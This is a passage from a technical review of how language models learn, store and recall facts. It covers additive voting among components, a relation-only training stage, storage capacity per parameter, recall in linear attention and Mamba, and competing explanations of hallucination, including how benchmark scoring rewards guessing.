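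A transformer adds the outputs of its components by design, so it is expected that the contributions add up. The more informative finding is that many components respond to only one part of the question, although this separation is incomplete. The attention of subject heads sometimes depends on the relation, which cannot happen in the linear model. In mixed heads, even the contribution from the relation's tokens often favours the right answer, because earlier layers have moved some information about the subject to those tokens. Preliminary results also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

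The study used a small handwritten set of facts and kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. It did not test crossed facts, such as the two World Cup finals, which additive voting cannot store. The study therefore shows that large models use something like additive voting for ordinary facts, but not that they rely on it alone.

A later intervention supports the idea that the relation contributes separately. Agarwal calculated the average difference between internal states for prompts with the same subject but different relations, then added this vector to the model's state. In middle layers, this switched the relation in 62 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while random vectors succeeded in at most 1.5 per cent. If the effect of a relation depended heavily on the subject, one average vector would not work for so many subjects.

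### How irrelevant context changes an answer

Additive voting has a weakness that one can test using only prompts and outputs. Suppose a question about the capital of France also mentions Japan. With votes of size 1, Paris gets two votes, from "France" and "capital", and Tokyo gets two, from "Japan" and "capital". If the prompt mentions Japan twice, Tokyo wins by three votes to two. The small model has no way to exclude the extra subject's votes, because each token's votes are the same in every prompt.

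In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) report similar errors in real models. GPT-2 normally completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but it answered "Chicago" when the prompt first stated that the tower is not in Chicago. They then tested GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B on 21,919 prompts, each with a true and a false answer. Before each prompt they put the sentence "Do not think of" followed by the false answer. This increased the share of prompts for which the false answer was more probable than the true one, and repeating the sentence up to five times increased it further.

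These experiments change the prompt, so they show that the added words cause the errors, but not that votes are the mechanism. The model could be copying a word it has just read, which is recall from the prompt. Jiang and colleagues argue that copying does not explain all the errors, because a related word can be enough. For example, mentioning "France" can push a model towards the false answer "French", as one would expect if tokens vote for whatever they are associated with. Some models were harder to mislead. LLaMA-2-7B needed a more elaborate prompt, and a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions could take some account of the word "not".

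Additive voting also predicts that misleading context should most easily override weakly stored facts. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Wikipedia after marking which people, places and other entities each passage mentions, so they know how often a subject and an answer appeared together. They then gave a one-billion-parameter model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model repeated the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training, as additive voting predicts.

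The same researchers found, however, that the model accepted a false answer more readily if that answer had also rarely appeared with the subject. Adding up associations without regard to the relation does not explain this result, because a stronger association between France and Rome should then have made the model more likely to accept Rome. Perhaps a model that has often read about France and Rome together has learned that they are related in some other way. The researchers compared frequencies as they occur in Wikipedia and did not vary them, so other differences between common and rare pairs may also contribute.

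### Whether answers of the right kind come first

In the artificial biographies, models learned which values an attribute can take before they learned which person had which value. To test directly whether this also happens in ordinary pretraining, one could ask factual questions of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and count how many of each checkpoint's wrong answers were of the right kind. Nobody seems to have published such a count for Pythia or OLMo, the two best-known families of models with public checkpoints, though several studies come close.

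*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts at 40 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 200,000, and again at the end of training. When the answers were mostly places, the model's first choice was right 80 per cent of the time by step 25,000. When the answers were names of people, it didn't reach that rate until step 70,000. From about step 65,000, the right name was among the model's ten most likely candidates much more often than it came first.

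Hakimi and colleagues infer that the model had already identified the right name as a candidate but still had to rank it correctly, as it would in a relation-only stage. But they did not check whether the other nine candidates were names of people, so the right name may have been competing with words of any kind. Their earliest checkpoint also came after 20 billion tokens, so they would have missed any relation-only stage that ended before then.

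During training, the number of attention heads associated with one relation's answers grew from 8 to 78, and the number associated with single facts grew from 11 to 99. Both groups were present at the first checkpoint and grew together, so there is no sign here that the model developed the heads for relations first. This analysis is observational, and the result depends partly on the threshold for counting a head as active.

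Chen and colleagues looked at much earlier checkpoints of Pythia-1B. On the Madrid prompt, the model started to predict "the" after about 10 steps, and "Spain" became likely only later. The model therefore first learned a word that commonly follows "in", rather than the right kind of answer. Similarly, the end token in the linear model can learn how common each answer is overall before the relations have any effect. Chen and colleagues tracked only these two words on this one prompt, so it is unknown whether other countries became likely before Spain did.

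Their other task is a better parallel, although it doesn't test recall of a stored fact because the answer is in the prompt. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Up to about step 1,000, the model mostly predicted "the" and gave the two names nearly equal probability. The probability of the right name began to rise after about step 500, and from step 2,000 the model preferred it to both the other name and "the". The model thus treated the names alike before it learned to choose between them.

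The checkpoints match the theory better on the role of frequency. In the small model's growth-rate formula, a token's weights grow in proportion to how often it appears. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the probability of correct recall in OLMo rises almost linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, and this relationship appears early in training. In the Wikipedia models of Gottesman and colleagues, the number of passages that mention the subject and answer together predicted accuracy better than the popularity of either one. This also fits the small model, where the weight from France to Paris grows through the questions whose answer is Paris.

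Ordinary training is less orderly than gradient flow. In Li and colleagues' equations for the small model, the subject and relation parts of a prediction only improve. Gottesman and colleagues compared a language model's checkpoints 20,000 steps apart and found that it both learned and forgot facts throughout training. It learned 8 per cent of the facts that had appeared one to ten times, and forgot 5.2 per cent of those that had appeared more than a thousand times.

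### How much a model can store

The capacity theorems predict that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* by training transformers of many sizes on artificial biographies. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their size. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit. With 1,000 appearances, even models without MLPs came close to 2 bits, so attention weights can store facts efficiently when a model has no MLPs.

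In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random sequences instead. A model cannot predict such sequences from general rules, so any improvement in its predictions has to come from memorisation. They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised it only from about 3.5 to 3.8. The two measurements need not agree, because one is of facts recalled on request and the other is of exact sequences.

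Both found that capacity grows linearly with size, as the theory predicts. The exact limit for one matrix with random embeddings is P log P = d²/2, or about 0.72 bits per matrix entry if we count log₂ P bits for each of the P associations. Trained transformers store roughly three to five times as much per parameter. They can do so because they also have nonlinear layers and trainable embeddings, which the single-matrix limit excludes.

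In models trained on ordinary text, too little repetition seems to limit recall before storage capacity does, at least for rare facts. The Wikipedia models answered 66 per cent of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4 per cent of all questions in a set dominated by rare facts. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store 2 billion bits, though it also has to use its weights for grammar and everything else it learns.

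### Linear attention and state-space models in use

Linear attention, used in models built for speed, keeps a running sum of fixed size, which limits how much of the current prompt the model can recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured this limit in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, using models they trained themselves. One type uses Kimi Delta Attention, the version of linear attention developed for Kimi Linear. In their main test, the prompt lists random pairs of tokens and later repeats the first token of a pair, and the model has to supply the second. Because the pairs change with every prompt, the model cannot store them in its weights.

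With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the running sum. Changing the total number of parameters made little difference if the size of the sum stayed the same. With a vocabulary four times as large, each pair needed 36 numbers, close to the 37 expected if the number needed grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, as in the theory of associative memory. Half of the 8,192 tokens could be answers, so each pair carries 12 bits, or 0.375 bits per number in the sum. This is about half the limit for a single matrix with the best possible weights.

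A single layer of the size used in the paper's language models could recall thousands of pairs when trained for the task. From a prompt with 4,096 pairs, a layer of plain linear attention recalled 3,018, and a layer of DeltaNet, a variant that corrects overlapping entries as it writes new ones, recalled 3,442.

Ordinary training on text left much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave language models of about 340 million parameters a passage of 2,048 tokens and asked them to reproduce it, supplying the correct previous tokens at each step. A softmax model predicted 95.4 per cent of the tokens and a DeltaNet model 56 per cent. After further training on copying, the DeltaNet model reached 99.8 per cent on passages twice as long, without a larger running sum. The researchers suggest that models learn little of this skill from web text because only about 1.7 per cent of tokens in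 their sample completed a rare word pair from earlier in the same text. When they repeated some sentences within the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context, the models recalled more from their prompts but became slightly worse at predicting text overall.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) reports experiments on stored facts in Mamba, a state-space model. Like linear attention, Mamba carries a fixed-size summary forward as it reads, but it controls what to keep and discard at each token. Restoring or swapping its internal states had strong effects on recall in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and in later layers at the prompt's last token. Editing the weights could also insert new facts. Both results match earlier findings in transformers, even though Mamba has neither softmax attention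 nor separate MLP layers. The experiments did not measure how many facts the weights hold.

Sharma and colleagues' findings in Mamba make it less likely that the route from subject to answer depends on the softmax. They examined a model that had finished training, so their findings do not show that Mamba learns facts in the same order as the linear attention model. Mamba's gates also depend on the input, so a token's contribution can change with its context, whereas in the small model it is fixed.

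## Whether the relation-only stage explains hallucination

In the relation-only stage, a model asked for France's capital names a random capital. Nichani and colleagues call this an instance of hallucination. Li and colleagues prefer the neutral term "feature separation" and mention "hallucination" only as the name others use. If the stage is an instance of hallucination, this phase in the training of a very small model could help explain the false statements chatbots make.

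### What counts as hallucination

Definitions of hallucination differ mainly in whether the model has to be confident. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reserves the word for cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". For their proofs in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count any plausible falsehood as a hallucination, however unsure the model was. Zucchet and colleagues look for overconfidence about facts that were absent or rare in training. They test the model on people it has never seen, and consider it overconfident if its loss is higher than that of a prediction from the attribute alone.

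A randomly chosen capital is a hallucination under the definition in Kalai and colleagues' proofs. It may also meet the other two definitions, depending on the probabilities from which it was chosen.

### Calibration in the relation-only stage

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. When a relation has eight equally common answers, a model in the relation-only stage gives each a probability of 1/8. Each answer is right for an eighth of the subjects, so the model is calibrated, and its probabilities correctly reflect its uncertainty about which answer is right.

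A false statement appears only when a program turns these probabilities into one answer. If the program draws an answer at random from them, it will be wrong seven times out of eight. If it picks the most probable answer, the result depends on differences too small to affect the loss. In the exact equations with equally common answers, the subject's votes give its true answers a tiny lead, so a program that always picked the top answer would name the right capital throughout the stage. In practice, noise in training can easily outweigh this lead. If some answers are more common than others, the relation's bias towards the common ones also outweighs it, and the program picks the same answer for every subject.

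A calibrated model can still be confidently wrong. If nine in ten countries in a table drive on the right, the relation-only prediction gives "right" a probability of 0.9 for every country, including Japan, which drives on the left. The stage can therefore produce confident falsehoods for relations with one dominant answer, but not for capitals, because no capital belongs to more than a few countries.

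The small model also has no way to decline a question, because it can output only answer tokens.

### Rare subjects when training stops

The relation-only stage could affect finished models if training stops before rare subjects have left it. The growth-rate formula implies that a subject's learning time is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency.

In the example with 64 subjects and 16 relations, the subject part would reach 90 per cent at time 1,233 for an ordinary subject, but only at about time 12,000 for one that appears a tenth as often. If training stopped at time 5,000, the rare subject would have come only as far as an ordinary one at time 500. Its subject part would be 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a pure guess, while the model's relation part would be above 99 per cent. The model would answer questions about ordinary subjects correctly and questions about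 the rare one from the relation alone.

A model in the relation-only stage would make errors that fit the type of question, such as naming the wrong city when asked for a capital, and its errors would lean towards common answers. If training contains a hundred times as many questions about the capital of France as about the capital of Tuvalu, the model predicts Paris with a hundred times the probability of Funafuti, even when the question is about Tuvalu.

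Recent work on rare entities partly fits this description. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models hallucinate more about facts that appear less often in training, and tend to replace them with statistically likely but wrong answers. *RPDR* (2026) notes that models confuse rare facts with more popular ones. Both draw on earlier studies, and neither classifies the errors by type. A popular answer could also come from interference between two similar subjects, in which case the model is not ignoring the subject.

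*TailNLG* (2026) found that language models have higher perplexity (are less certain about the text) on rare entities than on well-known ones. We would expect this if the models were making broad, relation-only predictions. However, models in this benchmark have to put a given fact into words, so the higher perplexity may reflect unfamiliar names rather than a failure to recall facts.

The most direct evidence that models make the kind of errors the relation-only stage predicts remains Li and colleagues' Pythia experiment. When the models were wrong, they gave another person's value for the requested attribute far more often than a value for a different attribute. The experiment did not vary how often people appeared, so it provides little evidence about rarity. Zucchet and colleagues did vary frequency in their run with "celebrities", but the model's accuracy on less common people does not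 show whether its wrong answers were guesses based on the attribute alone.

Studies of rare entities also need a reliable measure of rarity. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often entities appear in the knowledge base Wikidata with how often they appear in Dolma, a large collection of training text. On a logarithmic scale, the two counts had a correlation of only 0.29, so an entity that looks rare in a database may be common in the training data.

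### Confident answers about unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues tested their model throughout training on 16,000 invented people whose biographies were not in its training data. Shortly after the plateau ended, the model's loss on these people rose above the loss it would have had by predicting from the attribute alone. This kind of hallucination therefore starts when the relation-only stage ends.

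The model still gave its top answer a lower probability for people absent from its training data than for people in it, and spread the remaining probability more widely. One could therefore use these probabilities to detect some of the hallucinations.

The linear model with one-hot embeddings cannot reproduce this behaviour. The weights of a subject that never appears in training never change, so the model would go on answering from the relation alone. With overlapping embeddings, some of what the model learns about one subject carries over to similar subjects it has never seen. Suppose the embeddings of France and Japan have an inner product of 0.6, and the model has learned to narrow the choice to eight capitals and to give Paris a logit of 10 for France, with the other seven at 0. If Japan was never in the training data, it receives 0.6 of France's attention weight and 0.6 of its value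 weight, which gives Paris a logit of 3.6. The model then assigns Paris a probability of 0.84 as the capital of Japan, compared with more than 0.999 as the capital of France. This matches what Zucchet and colleagues observed, which is that models are overconfident on unseen subjects but somewhat less confident than on seen ones.

Something similar may happen with the biographies. The first and middle names come from a list of 900 and the last names from a list of 1,000, so a stranger's name consists of parts that appeared in other people's names during training.

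Pretrained models also respond to invented names. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) describes tests with fantasy names and synthetic German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names. The researchers collected cases in which a model ranked the same answer in its top three for at least five wordings of a question. The model cannot be recalling facts about people who do not exist, so it may be using cues in the name, such as its likely language. In the relation-only stage, by contrast, changing the name would not change the answer.

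### Damage from fine-tuning

Overconfidence also makes it harder to teach a model about new people later. Zucchet and colleagues took a model trained on 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had stored about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. The more new people they added, the more it lost. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial forgetting.

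Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so the researchers looked for the damage in the MLPs. They trained a small MLP without attention to store 8,192 pairs, then fine-tuned it on new pairs, and saw the same rapid loss of the stored pairs. The overlap between vectors may explain this. To learn that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, the model first has to lower the high score it gives Paris, and the same updates also lower the score of Paris for France.

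After this damage, the loss on the original people can return almost to its plateau level, but the model is not back in the relation-only stage. Zucchet and colleagues found that it still answered some questions about these people correctly. For the loss to be this high despite those correct answers, the model must do worse on other questions than it would by predicting from the attribute alone.

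Fine-tuning on people who were rare in the original training data did not cause the same rapid loss. In the run with celebrities, it raised accuracy on the less common people from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. More training therefore helped with incompletely learned facts, as one would expect if the model just learns rare subjects late.

### Stored facts that the model cannot reach

A model can also store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) proved when this happens in a model with one layer of softmax attention and an MLP. The facts all concern one relation, which the training text can express in Q phrasings, such as "was born in" or "hails from". The text states each frequent fact in K of these phrasings and each rare fact in only one. The model learns to predict the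 phrasing from the subject, and the answer from both.

Fine-tuning then introduces a question format containing the subject and a special token but none of the phrasings. The model trains on n questions about frequent facts, with their answers, and Xu and Chen test it on all the other facts.

If n is at least a constant times Q, the error rate after fine-tuning is at most

Q · exp(−nK² / (2Q²)).

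If nK/Q is below another constant, the error rate stays above a fixed positive level, even though the model has stored the facts. With 20 phrasings and 1,000 fine-tuning questions, the upper bound on the error rate is nearly zero if each frequent fact appeared in five phrasings. If each appeared in only one, the bound is 5.7, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. When fine-tuning changes the weights only by a low-rank update, as methods that use fewer computing resources do, the proof requires many more questions, on the order of mQ², where m is the MLP width.

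Xu and Chen say that fine-tuning must cover enough phrasings. After pretraining, a subject makes the model more likely to produce both its answer and the phrasings that usually follow it. The gradients they derive mainly suppress those phrasings after the question token, so that the model can produce the answer. Training on a question suppresses only the phrasings linked to its subject. If fine-tuning misses a phrasing, the model may continue "Marie Curie" with "was born in" instead of an answer. Under the theorem, any wrong token is an error, so a "hallucination" need not be a false statement.

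The researchers tested the predicted trends in larger models. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on facts about films and their directors from the question set PopQA, then fine-tuned it on questions. Accuracy on facts outside the fine-tuning set rose with the number of phrasings and the number of questions. In separate tests on artificial data, accuracy fell as the total number of phrasings grew.

The researchers also fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B on questions about capitals. It gave exactly the right answer 26.4 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on places with frequently viewed Wikipedia pages, and 20.9 per cent after fine-tuning on places with rarely viewed ones. This agrees with the theory, but the researchers selected places by page views rather than by the number of phrasings, so other effects of popularity could also explain the gap.

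Much larger models show a similar difference between storing a fact and recalling it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the answer when given the text that precedes it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the answer.

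GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall between a quarter and a third of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures by popularity were:

| Facts from Wikipedia pages | Stored | Recalled without reasoning, if stored |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |

If the model had learned only the relation for rare subjects, it could not have completed 94.5 per cent of these sentences. The relation-only stage in its pure form therefore explains few of this model's errors on Wikipedia facts. It could explain more in small models, since Gemma 3 with one billion parameters failed to store 85 per cent of the facts, while the 27-billion version failed to store 23 per cent.

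Slow learning of rare subjects could still contribute in the larger models, because a fact can be partly learned. Suppose the subject raises the right answer's logit to 3 and leaves the other candidates at 0. With 64 candidates, the right answer has a probability of 0.24. If the surrounding text rules out all but four candidates, the probability rises to 0.87. A partly learned fact would then pass the test for storage but fail an open question. Calderon and colleagues also found that, in models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning may help in the same way as the surrounding text, by adding words that support the right answer.

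### Facts that were never in the training data

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason for hallucination that does not depend on the architecture or the order of learning. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer the ones it has not seen. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of how often a new question will be about an unseen fact. They prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about this share. For example, if the share is 20 per cent, with 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each birthday, the bound is about 18 per cent. Training with cross-entropy favours calibration, so one should expect such errors after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or the option to answer "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).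 Miao and Kearns confirmed the roughly linear relationship between this share and the error rate in simulations with simple word-sequence models, reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025).

This bound does not explain the relation-only stage. Every fact in the task of Nichani and colleagues appears repeatedly, so the bound allows zero error, and the model eventually reaches it. The model makes errors on the plateau because it has not finished learning facts that are in the data.

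The second part of Kalai and colleagues' argument, about how developers grade models, applies to both. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has eight equally likely candidate answers, guessing earns 0.125 points on average and declining earns none. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing would lose 0.75 points on average. Developers who optimise models for the usual scores therefore reward them for turning calibrated uncertainty into a definite claim.

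### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about which questions a model gets wrong and how:

| Explanation | Facts affected | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Relation-only stage | In the training data, but rare | Probabilities match how common each answer is and do not depend on the subject |
| Overconfidence about strangers | Subject absent from the training data | One answer gets too high a probability, and it changes with the name |
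| Damage from fine-tuning | Recalled before fine-tuning | An earlier copy of the model answers correctly |
| Stored but unreachable | In the training data, in few phrasings | The model answers correctly in the original wording |
| Statistical bound | Absent from the training data | Errors remain however long training lasts on the same data |

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the relation-only stage from overconfidence. A relation-only model that spreads its probability evenly over eight candidates is right an eighth of the time, and so is an overconfident model that puts most of its probability on a random candidate. The overconfident model has a higher loss, which distinguishes the two. Another check is to ask the same question about many subjects, since only the overconfident model's probabilities should change with the subject.

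A rare fact that the model has only partly learned is harder to distinguish from one that it has stored but cannot retrieve, since extra context helps with both. Fine-tuning on questions about other facts could separate the two cases. Under Xu and Chen's theory, this fine-tuning should make a stored fact retrievable without the model seeing that fact again. A partly learned fact should improve mainly when the model sees it more often. To run these tests on ordinary pretraining, researchers would need a model's checkpoints and a count of how often each fact appears in its training text. OLMo would be suitable because its developers have published both its checkpoints and its training data.
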